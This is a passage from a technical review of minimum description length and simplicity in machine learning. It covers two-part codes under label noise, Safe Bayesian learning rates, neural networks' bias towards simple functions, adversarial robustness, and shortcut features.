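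The penalty coefficient must also be large enough for these small amounts to matter. Musat shows that minimising data length plus the weight penalty can compress almost as well as the ideal two-part code, but only if the coefficient grows like δ^(−p) log₂ C, where C is the length of that ideal code. If δ is 0.001, p is 2 and C is a million bits, the coefficient has to be about 20 million. With a coefficient of 1, a thousand weights of size 0.001 would add only 0.001 to the objective, even if they shortened the encoded data by thousands of bits. Rounding the weights would therefore not have made the L2 penalty in Abudy and colleagues' experiments behave like MDL.

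Musat's guarantee is also weaker in one respect than that of Shaw and colleagues, because it allows the difference from the ideal length to grow without limit, as long as that difference becomes small relative to the total.

The theorem concerns only the smallest weights that can compute a function. Musat also asked whether choosing weights at random would favour functions with short programs, as Solomonoff's prior does, and got a partly negative answer. Suppose one draws the weights independently and keeps enlarging the network. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small total weight become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost every network produces no output.

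### Why training misses short descriptions

None of these theorems shows that training will find the network with the shortest description. Shaw and colleagues tested this on an algorithmic task for which they constructed a simple transformer by hand. Their smooth objective favoured this transformer, which also predicted well on new cases. But standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find a similarly simple solution.

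In Hinton and van Camp's peptide experiment, by contrast, the search easily found the network with the shortest description, but that network was useless. Hinton and van Camp needed a better code or more data, whereas a better optimiser might have helped Shaw and colleagues.

Abudy and colleagues argue that ordinary training may work only because it minimises its objective imperfectly, since a perfect minimum would overfit. They conclude that researchers should choose the right objective from the start. That is reasonable, but the peptide network shows that a description-length objective can also give better predictions when the search stops early. Whether description length is the right objective depends on the code and the amount of data.

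They suggest two ways to apply MDL to larger networks. One is to develop hardware and software that speed up searches such as genetic algorithms, which don't need a smooth objective. The other is to find a smooth approximation to the description length that gradient descent can minimise. Shaw and colleagues already had a smooth objective with strong theoretical guarantees, so smoothness alone does not solve the search problem.

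## Does rewarding simplicity protect a learner from wrong labels?

Rewarding simplicity protects a learner from some of the harm from wrong labels, but the ordinary two-part code often doesn't reward it enough. A learner that minimises this code's length can settle on a rule much worse than the best one available, however many examples it sees. In theory, the remedy is to give the model's length more weight as the number of examples grows. It is mostly unknown whether this helps trained neural networks, because hardly anyone seems to have tested it with a known share of wrong labels.

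### What it costs to memorise errors

A randomly wrong label follows no pattern, so a learner can fit it only by storing it. Suppose a 200-bit rule gives the right answer for all of 10,000 examples, and someone then flips 1,000 of the labels at random. Specifying which 1,000 takes about 10,000 × H(0.1), or 4,690 bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A model that fits every label therefore needs nearly 5,000 bits instead of 200. Penalizing each bit of the model would seem to strongly discourage a learner from fitting the wrong labels.

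But the two-part code also counts the bits needed to correct the model's mistakes. If the sender states the 200-bit rule, the receiver still needs a list of the 1,000 exceptions, which takes 4,690 bits and brings the total to 4,890. If the model contains the exceptions, the list is empty, but the model takes 4,890 bits plus a little overhead. The two totals differ only by this overhead, so a code that counts both parts equally gives the learner little reason to prefer the clean rule to a model that has memorised every error.

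This near-tie would be harmless if memorised errors affected only the examples they came from. In the shortest programs, they also affect new cases.

### The shortest program that fits every label

In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, Manoj and Srebro (2023) analyzed a learner that chooses the shortest program that fits every training label, including the wrong ones. This exact fit, called interpolation, is possible only if no input appears with two different labels.

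One interpolating program consists of the clean rule and a table of the 1,000 inputs with flipped labels. New inputs are almost never in the table, so this program predicts as well as the clean rule. But the table has to identify each of those inputs. If distinguishing an input from the others requires its first 30 binary digits, the table takes up 30,000 bits.

A much shorter program doesn't identify the inputs at all. Imagine a function that marks inputs at random, each with probability 0.1, and a program that reverses the clean rule's answer on every marked input. The program fits the data if, among the 10,000 training inputs, the function happens to mark exactly the 1,000 with flipped labels. The probability of this is

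0.1^1,000 × 0.9^9,000 ≈ 2^(−4,690).

A numbered list of somewhat more than 2^4,690 such functions will therefore probably contain one that fits, and stating its number takes about 4,690 bits. Manoj and Srebro prove that a single list can work for every possible choice of 10,000 inputs and 1,000 flipped labels. They know of no direct way to construct it, so their program tries all possible lists in order and uses the first that works. This would take an extremely long time, but running time doesn't add to a program's length. The overhead is about 45 bits in this example, plus a constant for the instructions.

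The mistakes spread beyond the training examples because the chosen function also marks about 10% of all new inputs, and the program reverses the correct answer on those. Compared with the true answers, the program is wrong on about 10% of new inputs and the clean rule on none. If the new labels contain the same noise, the program disagrees with a label when it reverses the answer and the label is correct, or when it keeps the answer and the label is wrong. This happens in about 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, compared with 10% for the clean rule.

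Given enough examples, any other interpolating program of about the same length must also depart from the clean rule on about 10% of new inputs. Any interpolating program needs about 4,690 bits to reproduce the noise, and it departs from the clean rule on 10% of the training examples. If its rate on other inputs were very different, the program would help someone guess which inputs were in the training set. It would then have to contain information about those inputs, and it has hardly any bits left for that. These spare bits matter less as the number of examples grows, so in the limit the rate must be 10% on all inputs.

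When a fraction L of the labels are wrong, the error of the shortest program that fits every training label tends to 2L(1 − L). This is tempered overfitting, in which fitting the noise makes a learner's predictions worse, but still better than chance. Manoj and Srebro note that certain neural networks behave in much the same way, as does the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar training example.

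A weaker result also holds without any assumption about where the wrong labels come from. If some fairly short program has error L, the limiting error of the shortest interpolating program is at most 1 − 2^(−H(L)).

| Error of the clean rule | Shortest interpolating program, random flips | Upper limit for any source |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 27.8% |
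| 20% | 32.0% | 39.4% |
| 40% | 48.0% | 49.0% |

Manoj and Srebro don't know whether any source raises the error above the figure in the middle column. For some sources, fitting the wrong labels adds no error. Suppose the labels are coin tosses in a recognisable fifth of cases and always correct in the rest. Any answer in that fifth is wrong half the time, so the best possible rule and the shortest interpolating program are both wrong 10% of the time.

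The theorems depend on measuring simplicity by program length. They don't cover a learner that chooses the smallest neural network or the fastest program that fits the data, because the short program in the proof takes so long to run. Manoj and Srebro say that an efficient way to generate the random-looking functions would extend the results to those learners, but they don't know of one.

### Giving the model's length more weight

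Most learners don't have to fit every label. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, studied a learner that may leave some labels unfitted and chooses the rule h with the smallest value of

λ × (length of h) + (bits to list its mistakes on the m examples).

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary two-part code. As λ shrinks towards 0, the learner prioritizes fitting every label, and a larger λ penalizes long rules more heavily. Zhu and Srebro asked how large the learner's error can be, after any number of examples, if the code contains a short rule with an error of L.

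Their worst case is a long list of rules, each of which outputs a different digit of the input. Suppose the first rule is wrong in 10% of cases and has a codeword of about 3 bits. All the others are wrong in 25% of cases, and for a given correct label they make their mistakes independently. The probability that any particular one of these poor rules labels all 10,000 examples correctly by luck is 0.75^10,000, or about 2^(−4,150).

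A list of somewhat more than 2^4,150 poor rules will therefore probably include one that makes no mistakes on the examples. Stating its place in the list takes about 4,150 bits, plus a few dozen to make the code a prefix code. The good rule takes only 3 bits, but stating its exceptions takes another 4,690. With λ = 1, the learner selects the poor rule and is wrong in 25% of new cases instead of 10%.

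More data doesn't help. With a million examples, describing the lucky rule takes about 415,000 bits, while describing the exceptions to the good rule takes about 469,000. Both numbers grow in proportion to the amount of data, so the lucky rule's advantage grows too.

With λ = 2, the lucky rule's 4,150 bits count as 8,300, so it is no longer chosen. But a less lucky rule can still be chosen. Suppose the poor rules are wrong in 15% of cases. Among the first 2^1,150 or so, one will probably be wrong on only 3% of the training examples. Its score is 2 × 1,150 = 2,300 bits for the rule plus about 1,950 for its mistakes. The total is about 4,250, which is again less than 4,690.

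Zhu and Srebro found the exact limit for every positive λ. Finding a rule that has a true error of q, but by luck a training error of only p, takes about

D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

bits per example, and listing its mistakes takes H(p) bits per example. The worst-case error is the q at which the smallest value of λD(p‖q) + H(p), over all p up to one half, equals H(L). For λ ≤ 1, the luckiest rule makes no mistakes at all on the examples, and the formula reduces to 1 − 2^(−H(L)/λ). If the best rule has an error of 10%, the limits are:

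| Weight λ on the rule's length | Worst-case error with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 72.8% |
| 0.47 | 50% |
| 1 | 27.8% |
| 2 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 11.0% |
| 100 | 10.1% |

When λ is 1 or more, the learner's error stays below 50% as long as the best rule's does, so the overfitting is tempered. But when there is little noise, the learner's error can be many times the best rule's. At λ = 1, if the best rule has an error of 1%, the learner's error is only guaranteed to be at most 5.4%, and the ratio between the two can grow without limit as the best rule's error approaches zero.

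As λ tends to 0, the worst-case error is 100%, whereas under Manoj and Srebro's result, the shortest interpolating program never does worse than 27.8% at this noise level. The two results are consistent because they concern different codes. A general programming language can always memorise the flipped labels in about 4,690 bits, so the shortest interpolating program can't be much longer than that. The list of single-digit rules has no way to memorise labels, so a learner that must fit every label has to go down the list until it finds a rule that happens to fit them all, however bad that rule is on new cases.

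### Why the weight has to grow with the data

No fixed weight λ removes all the excess error. At 10% noise, the excess is roughly 0.1/λ for large λ, so λ must grow with the number of examples for the error to approach 10%. Statisticians call a method consistent if its error approaches that of the best available rule as data accumulate.

The weight λ can also grow too fast. Encoding all m labels takes at most m bits, so a longer rule can never save more than m bits on the labels. If λ is greater than m, each extra bit in the rule adds more than m to the score, so the learner chooses the shortest rule regardless of the data. Zhu and Srebro prove that the learner's error can approach 50% if λ stays above 10m.

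Between these extremes they give a guarantee. Let h be a good rule of |h| bits. The learner's expected error exceeds that of h by at most a constant times

1/λ + λ(|h| + log₂ m)/m + √(log₂³ m / m),

divided by 1 − 2L. The 1/λ term limits the damage from lucky rules, and the next term limits the damage from avoiding long ones. Both vanish if λ grows without limit but more slowly than m/log m. What happens between m/log m and 10m is unknown.

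The best balance is λ = √(m/(|h| + log₂ m)). For a 200-bit rule, λ is about 7 with 10,000 examples and 67 with a million. A learner doesn't know the length of the best rule in advance, but any λ proportional to √m gives a similar rate of improvement.

This is close to the balance in the Occam bound. For the list of single-digit rules with 10,000 examples, the bound limits the good rule's true error to about 12% and the lucky rule's to about 38%. A learner that minimises the bound therefore chooses the good rule, even though the lucky rule has the shorter two-part code.

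The shortest description of the data can give the wrong answer even when the code works correctly. The lucky rule shortens the message by about 500 bits because of how it performs on these 10,000 examples, but the learner needs a rule that performs well on new ones.

### When the noise is not what the code assumes

This failure is possible because the code contains only single-digit rules. When the good rule is wrong, most of the other digits still indicate the right label, so a learner that combined many digits could correct the mistake. The code also treats the good rule's mistakes as random flips, although they are predictable from the rest of the input. None of the models available to the learner describes the true source, a situation called misspecification.

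If the wrong labels are random flips of the labels given by a rule in the code, the ordinary two-part code with λ = 1 is consistent. Zhu and Srebro attribute this result to Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover's 1991 analysis of MDL. Random flips contain no pattern for another rule to fit, so wrong rules can't gain the 500-bit lead they have in the list of digits.

The guarantee doesn't determine how many examples are enough. The error eventually approaches L for any particular code and source, but however many examples the learner has, there is some code and source for which its error is still noticeably above L. Zhu and Srebro show that this worst-case error is at most 2L(1 − L) in the limit, or 18% for 10% noise, but they don't know whether it can be that high.

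Grünwald and Langford had already proved in 2004, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, that two-part MDL can settle permanently on a poor rule under misspecification. They published a journal version in 2007. In one of their constructions, the wrong labels are concentrated on difficult cases, which is closer to how labels go wrong in practice.

Suppose 60% of cases are easy, and every rule gets them right, while the other 40% are hard. The good rule is wrong on a quarter of the hard cases, so its overall error is 10%, and no rule could do better. The poor rules guess on the hard cases, so their error is 20%. Of 10,000 examples, about 4,000 are hard. Specifying a poor rule that happens to guess all of them correctly takes about 4,000 bits, while listing the good rule's exceptions takes 4,690 bits, so MDL selects the poor rule.

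Here the code includes the best possible rule and is wrong only about the noise. It assumes a 10% error rate for every case, when the rate is 25% for the hard cases and zero for the easy ones. A code with a separate rate for each kind would need about 4,000 × H(0.25), or 3,245 bits, for the good rule's exceptions, and the good rule would be selected. Grünwald and Langford mention decision trees with a separate noise rate for each branch as a way to avoid this misspecification, although this makes the space of models much larger.

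A strong prior in favour of the good rule doesn't help. Even if the good rule has 99% of the total prior probability, which shortens its codeword to about 0.015 bits, the learner still prefers the poor rules, because nearly all of the good rule's total description length comes from the exceptions.

Grünwald and Langford proved that the error could approach H(L)/2, which is 23% when the best rule has an error of 10%. The largest gap their proof gives is 16 percentage points, when the best rule has an error of 20% and the learner's error approaches 36%. Zhu and Srebro improved on these figures with exact values of 27.8% and 39.4% for the same two cases.

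Such a failure requires a set of rules with infinite VC dimension and a code that can describe rules far down the list in few bits. Using 2 log₂ k bits for the k-th rule instead of log₂ k considerably reduces the possible damage, much as setting λ = 2 does. Grünwald and Langford also concede that their way of turning yes-or-no rules into probabilities is less common than the corresponding method for rules with graded outputs, and that they had not extended the proof to those rules. But they point out that misspecification is very hard to avoid in classification, because people seldom know how the noise arises. They also proved that minimising the Occam bound is consistent whether or not the model is true.

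### Averaging over many rules

Grünwald and Langford showed that noise can also mislead a Bayesian mixture, even though it combines many rules instead of choosing one as the two-part code does. In their constructions, nearly all the mixture's weight moves to poor rules that happened to fit. They also showed that the mixture's error, averaged over the sequence of examples, ends up no higher than H(L), or 47% for L = 10%.

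Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, extended the exact results to a learner that outputs a probability distribution over rules and draws one at random for each prediction. They replaced the length of a rule with the number of bits by which this distribution departs from a prior fixed in advance. Hinton and van Camp's bits-back argument gives the same quantity for a noisy weight. The worst-case errors are the same as those in the table for Zhu and Srebro's learner, falling from 27.8% at λ = 1 towards 10% as λ grows.

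With λ = 1, the method is equivalent to a familiar statistical procedure. It estimates the noise rate from the data and then applies Bayes' rule as if that rate were known. Other values of λ correspond to adding a prior on the noise rate η, proportional to

((1 − η)^λ + η^λ)^(−m/λ).

For λ above 1, this prior is largest at η = 0.5 and becomes more sharply peaked there as the number of examples m grows. To avoid overfitting, the learner in effect has to assume that the labels are noisier than they look, and to assume this more firmly as it gets more data. A Bayesian wouldn't normally choose such a prior, because a belief about the noise shouldn't depend on how many examples someone collects. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the limit, any fixed prior on the noise rate gives the same result as λ = 1.

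The lower limits on the error also hold for a full Bayesian method, which averages over noise rates instead of estimating one. Zhu and colleagues could not prove the matching upper limits, so it is unknown exactly how badly this method can perform, or whether letting λ grow makes it consistent.

### Too many easy points

The constructions for classification are artificial, with endless lists of rules included only so that some will fit the data by chance. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014, revised journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrated a similar failure in ordinary curve fitting by experiment, but did not prove it.

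Each data point depended on the toss of a fair coin. On heads, x was drawn uniformly at random from −1 to 1, and y was normally distributed around 0. On tails, the point was exactly (0, 0). The best prediction of y is 0 everywhere, which is also the simplest curve available. The learner was a standard Bayesian mixture of polynomials of degree 0 to 50, with substantial prior probability on the simple ones.

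With 100 points, the mixture produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly, although it did better than least squares without a penalty. In the main experiments, which used many independent input variables instead of powers of x, the mixture shifted its weight to more and more complex models as the data increased. The same method worked very well when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), even though those points lie exactly on the correct curve and would be expected to make the problem easier.

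The model assumes the same amount of scatter everywhere, but the data have none at (0, 0) and a good deal elsewhere. No single polynomial with constant scatter can describe this pattern. A mixture can imitate it if it contains many complicated curves that all pass close to (0, 0) and disagree elsewhere. Such a mixture encodes the data in fewer bits than the best single model in the family, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression, but it predicts the average value of y poorly. The mixture is adequate for compression alone, but its short code is not the sign of good predictions that it was supposed to be.

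Their remedy is to reduce the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to the power η, a learning rate between 0 and 1, so that each bit of misfit counts as only η bits. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Setting η to 0.4 favors the same model as multiplying every model's description length by 2.5, so this remedy and Zhu and Srebro's λ are two forms of the same idea.

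The Safe Bayesian method chooses the rate by going through the data in order and checking how well the results from earlier points predict later ones. For the 100 points, it chose about 0.4 and predicted very well. Across the experiments, it did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right. AIC, BIC and cross-validation all had serious problems with the same kind of data.

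In a simpler version with a fixed amount of scatter, cross-validation came close to the Safe Bayesian method when it used squared errors, but it did not work when it used code length. Estimating the rate with Bayesian methods also failed, because it penalised complexity far too little. Both failures fit the diagnosis, since both approaches rely on code length, which hypercompression makes misleading.

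Having half the data lie on a single point is an extreme case, and Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to tell whether the problem arises in real data. Their experiment also concerns uneven measurement noise, not wrong labels, but it shows that the failure can occur without an unusual list of rules.

### What is known about trained networks

Blier and Ollivier's experiment with random MNIST labels comes closest to a direct test on a neural network. Minimising the variational code length kept the network from memorising the labels. By the calculation for 10,000 examples, storing random labels in the weights should take about as many bits as listing them separately, so the network could instead have memorised them.

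The network didn't memorise the wrong labels, probably because the variational code uses so many bits to store noise in the weights. This code was much longer than the prequential code on the true labels. If storing 4,690 bits' worth of errors in the weights took 9,000 bits, the clean rule would give a two-part code more than 4,000 bits shorter, even with λ = 1. An inefficient code may therefore protect a network from randomly flipped labels better than an ideal one. Like a larger λ, it would also make useful but complicated patterns harder to learn.

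That experiment replaced all the labels, so there was no accuracy to protect. A more practical test is to train a network on partly wrong labels and see whether rewarding a short description during training improves its predictions.

Brandao, Duffner and colleagues (2023), in *Is My Neural Net Driven by the MDL Principle?*, measured how strongly small changes to an input affect a trained network's output, for several datasets and types of noise. Under certain assumptions, these sensitivities should follow a power law or a lognormal distribution if the network follows their version of MDL. The measurements matched this prediction, which suggests that ordinary training on noisy data already follows the principle implicitly. This is fairly weak evidence, because many unrelated processes also produce these distributions. The experiments measured simplicity without rewarding it, so they can't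 show what a reward would add.

There appear to be very few direct tests. Abudy and colleagues rewarded short descriptions in their experiments, but their training strings contained no errors. A suitable test would flip a known share of the training labels, train the same network with and without a description-length penalty, and compare accuracy on correctly labelled cases. It would also need to vary λ and the number of examples. If practice resembles Zhu and Srebro's worst case, a penalty that works well on 10,000 examples will be too weak for a million.

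## Does simplicity help when inputs are corrupted or conditions change?

Simplicity helps when inputs change only if the simplest rule that fits the training data relies on something that still holds after the change, and often it doesn't. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions even when training doesn't reward short descriptions, and in several experiments this tendency made them depend on a single fragile feature. It can also keep a network from learning a complicated feature that would fail later. The outcome depends on how much data the learner has and on what it can read.

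Here the labels are right, but the inputs the learner meets in use differ from those it trained on. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a network that tells white swans from bears by colour alone. Random corruption, such as speckle in a dark photograph, isn't aimed at the network and would seldom hide the colour. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to cause a wrong answer, perhaps by tinting the pixels that matter most. Distribution shift can cause errors even when the image is undamaged, since the network would mistake a polar bear in a clear photograph for a swan.

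### Networks prefer simple functions without a penalty

A Boolean function of seven inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible rows of seven binary digits. Its outputs, listed in a fixed order, form a string of 128 binary digits, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time.

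They measured each function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which counts the distinct phrases in the string and is crude for strings this short. The choice of measure does not seem to matter much. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) also used other measures, such as the number of operations in a short logical formula for the function, and Mingard and colleagues report that the results are similar.

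The random networks computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. A function's probability roughly halved with each additional bit of complexity, as a program's weight does in Solomonoff's prior. The exact rate matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If the probability fell only like 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 would together be about a thousand times as likely as those of complexity 20.

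Mingard and colleagues weakened the network's bias toward simple functions by drawing the weights from a wider distribution. With the widest distribution, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network nearly always computed one of them.

They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 rows until the networks made no mistakes there, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 examples, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the networks strongly biased toward simplicity made clearly fewer errors than the weakly biased ones. The difference shrank for more complex targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. The strongly biased networks tended to learn functions simpler than the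 target, while the weakly biased ones tended to learn more complex functions.

Most of this preference seems to be present before training begins. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the probability that the level's most accurate functions would fit the examples. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that training found. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are too large for this calculation, more widely spread starting weights also led to more errors.

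These experiments weakened the preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues could not strengthen it much, so they did not test whether an added reward for simplicity would help an ordinary network. They warn that too strong a preference makes complex functions hard to find. Sterkenburg lists their paper among several that use Solomonoff's theory to help explain deep learning. However, his argument about approximations implies that resembling Solomonoff's prior would not justify a learner's predictions.

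The test rows were also intact and came from the same small table as the training rows. The effects of changing inputs are easier to study when the experimenter can control a simple feature and a complex one separately in the data.

### Features that a network ignores

In one such dataset that Shah and colleagues made, each input had fifty coordinates, and any one of them was enough to determine the label. The first was simple, because positive values meant one label and negative values the other. Each of the other forty-nine had five bands of values with alternating labels, so a rule that used one of these coordinates needed four cut-off points instead of one.

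After training networks of several types, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some coordinates among the test inputs, which breaks their connection with the labels. The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the simple coordinate was shuffled, but shuffling all forty-nine banded coordinates changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The networks could learn the banded coordinates, since they did so perfectly when the simple one was missing from the data. In another test, they used only the one simple coordinate, although the data also contained 249 banded ones.

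The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these combined images used only the digit, and swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their answers. Yet one of these networks could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when it was trained on the photographs alone.

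A two-part code also penalizes redundant inputs. If the first coordinate already determines every label, describing a second one adds bits to the model and saves none on the data. The shortest description therefore omits the redundant coordinates, which a learner would need if the first became unreliable.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. Gradient descent gives the simple coordinate by far the larger weight, even if the gap between the two labels is much narrower in that coordinate than in the banded one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023) point out that the earlier experiments used partly artificial datasets because "features" are hard to define in natural ones. They define the term rigorously for one-hidden-layer networks and find the same bias.

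Networks can even ignore features that predict better than the one they use. In another of Shah and colleagues' datasets, the simple coordinate was uninformative in 10% of cases, so a rule that used it could be right at most 95% of the time. The other coordinates had seven bands each and allowed perfect accuracy. Networks of six sizes still used only the simple coordinate and got about 95% of new cases right. Without that coordinate, they learned the banded ones perfectly from the same number of examples. Searching over learning rates and other training settings made no difference.

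A learner that minimised description length could show the same apparent failure. Suppose a banded rule takes 10,000 bits more to state than the simple one. The simple rule needs about one extra bit for each uninformative case, an average of 0.1 bits per example, so the banded rule gives a shorter total description only after 100,000 examples. If the simple coordinate is missing, the alternative is to list the labels at one bit each, and the banded rule gives a shorter total after about 10,000 examples. Shah and colleagues did not measure description lengths, so this is only a possible explanation of their result.

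### Random noise and chosen perturbations

A simple rule can withstand random corruption quite well and still be very easy to attack. In the fifty-coordinate data, the simple coordinate lies between 0.1 and 1 for one label and between −1 and −0.1 for the other. If a network uses only this coordinate, an adversary who may move each input by a distance of 1 can change practically every answer by shifting that coordinate alone. A random move of the same length is spread over all fifty coordinates, so it typically shifts the simple one by about 0.14 and changes only about 2% of the answers.

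Shah and colleagues found such attacks on their trained networks. Adding the same small perturbation to every input was enough to ruin a network's performance. On the combined images, 99.3% of the perturbation fell on the digit. A perturbation designed for one type of network also worked well on others, since they all relied on the same feature.

A rule that averaged the predictions from all fifty coordinates would be harder to attack. The adversary would have to alter a large share of them, and the distance needed grows as the square root of their number, a factor of about seven for fifty coordinates. But this rule takes many more bits to state than the simple one and labels the training data no better. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) names this conflict in its title.

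Two common remedies did not remove the problem. Combining several independently trained networks helped a little, but every network used none of the banded coordinates. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed inputs, made networks somewhat more robust when there were several simple features to combine, but they still did not use the complex features.

A different argument against small models comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They studied networks that fit every training example and asked how sharply the output must change as the input moves. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest change in its output per unit of distance in its input, so a small constant means that small perturbations have little effect. For n examples with d coordinates each, and a network with p parameters, they prove that this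 constant is at least of order

√(nd/p).

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 60,000 parameters that interpolates these images would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 28. Lowering that bound to 1 would take about 47 million parameters. Smooth interpolation takes d times as many parameters as interpolation alone, where d is the input dimension (784 for MNIST).

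The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means roughly that any slowly changing function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. High-dimensional normal distributions have this property, but real images may not. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption and concludes that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives a bound of n^(1/d) for general bounded data. For MNIST this is about 1.01, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

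The law also concerns fitting noise. Under isoperimetry, a slowly changing function is nearly constant on the data, so a given one is extremely unlikely to match random errors in the labels. As with lucky rules, a learner can find one that does only in an enormous list of functions. Stating that function's place in the list takes on the order of nd bits, whereas listing the errors takes at most about n.

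A learner rewarded for short descriptions therefore has no reason to memorise errors smoothly. It can list them separately or leave them unfitted. If it doesn't fit the noise, Bubeck and Sellke's law puts no lower limit on its size. A constant function, for example, is perfectly smooth and has one parameter. Their result counts against small models that interpolate noisy data, but not against short rules in general.

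Pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, could help or hurt its ability to recognise corrupted images. It might remove weights that store accidental details of the training images. It might equally remove the weights that respond to a second, redundant feature, so that the network does as well as before on clear photographs but worse on speckled ones. Accuracy on clear photographs doesn't show which has happened, so one has to test the pruned network on corrupted images.

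### How the amount of data changes the preferred feature

Photographs of water birds usually have water in the background. A network that learns to identify the birds by the water has learned a shortcut, a rule that works in training but fails when conditions change, for example when a photograph shows a duck on a lawn.

Because shortcuts are often simple, *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have gone unsolved for decades. One of its proposals is to train a small network on a dataset first. If that network does well on a problem that ought to be hard, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

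But an unreliable rule can also be more complex than the right one. Marty and colleagues studied both possibilities in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5, and each image offered several clues:

- The shape of the digit is the reliable clue. The experimenters could flip some of the labels at random to make it less accurate.
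- The digit's colour depends on the label and on which of two environments the image comes from. Green means a low digit in one environment and a high digit in the other. If 75% of the images come from one environment, colour alone predicts the label 75% of the time.
- A column of 32 pixels at the right edge carries a watermark from a set of patterns that belongs to one environment. A network that has memorised the patterns can tell which environment it is looking at, and the environment and the colour together give the label exactly, even if it has been flipped.

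For a rule that takes L bits to state and leaves an average of h bits per label, the expected two-part code for N examples has the length

L + hN.

Plotted against N, this is a straight line that starts at L and has slope h. A complex, accurate rule starts higher than a simple, inaccurate one but rises more slowly. Given its own N, the learner chooses the rule whose line is lowest.

Take 75% of the images from one environment and flip 15% of the labels. If the rules had the illustrative lengths in the second column, the totals would be:

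| Rule | Bits to state | Bits per label | Total, 1,000 examples | Total, 20,000 | Total, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.81 | 900 | 16,300 | 81,200 |
| Digit shape | 2,100 | 0.61 | 2,700 | 14,300 | 63,100 |
| Watermark and colour | 20,100 | 0 | 20,100 | 20,100 | 20,100 |

Two lines cross where the difference in bits to state the features equals N times the difference in bits per label. Digit shape overtakes colour at 2,000/0.201, or about 9,900 examples, and the watermark overtakes digit shape at 18,000/0.61, or about 29,500. The learner therefore uses digit shape, the reliable feature, only between about 9,900 and 29,500 examples. It uses the simple shortcut, colour, below that range and the complex shortcut, the watermark, above it.

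Such a range need not exist. If the watermark rule took only 5,100 bits to state, the learner would switch directly from colour to the watermark at about 6,200 examples, and digit shape would never give the shortest total description.

An extra reward for simplicity moves the range but doesn't specifically favour the reliable feature. Multiplying the length of each rule by λ, as in the remedy for wrong labels, also multiplies both crossing points by λ. With 100,000 examples, λ = 5 would move the range to between about 50,000 and 148,000, and the learner would switch from the watermark to digit shape. With 20,000 examples, however, λ = 3 would move the start of the range to about 30,000, and the learner would switch from digit shape to colour.

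Marty and colleagues tested whether trained networks switch features where the lines cross. They estimated L for each feature from the prequential learning curve of a network trained with all the other features shuffled. To find the actual switch, they trained networks on the full images and shuffled one feature at a time in the test set. They placed the switch at the number of training examples where shuffling the new feature starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

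They tested each end of the range in a separate set-up. For the lower end, they used no watermarks or flipped labels and took 75% of the images from one environment. For the upper end, they made the environments equally common, so colour alone was useless, flipped 15% of the labels, and used fifty watermarks per environment. They then varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. Across these configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in value.

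As the formula implies, networks stopped using a feature earlier when it was less accurate. The paper gives contradictory accounts of how the number of watermarks affects the switch away from digit shape. According to the main text, more watermarks delay it, but according to a figure caption, they bring it forward. The main text must be right, because more patterns make the watermark rule longer without increasing the bits it saves on each label, so it takes more examples for the savings to make up for the rule's length. In the example, increasing that length from 20,100 to 40,100 bits moves the switch from 29,500 examples to about 62,300.

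The high correlation is good evidence that the trade-off between L and h matters, but the test is not fully independent. Marty and colleagues measured a feature's description length by how quickly a network learns that feature on its own, so they predicted which feature a network would choose partly from how fast the same kind of network had learned each one. They did not show that the networks would have short descriptions in some other code.

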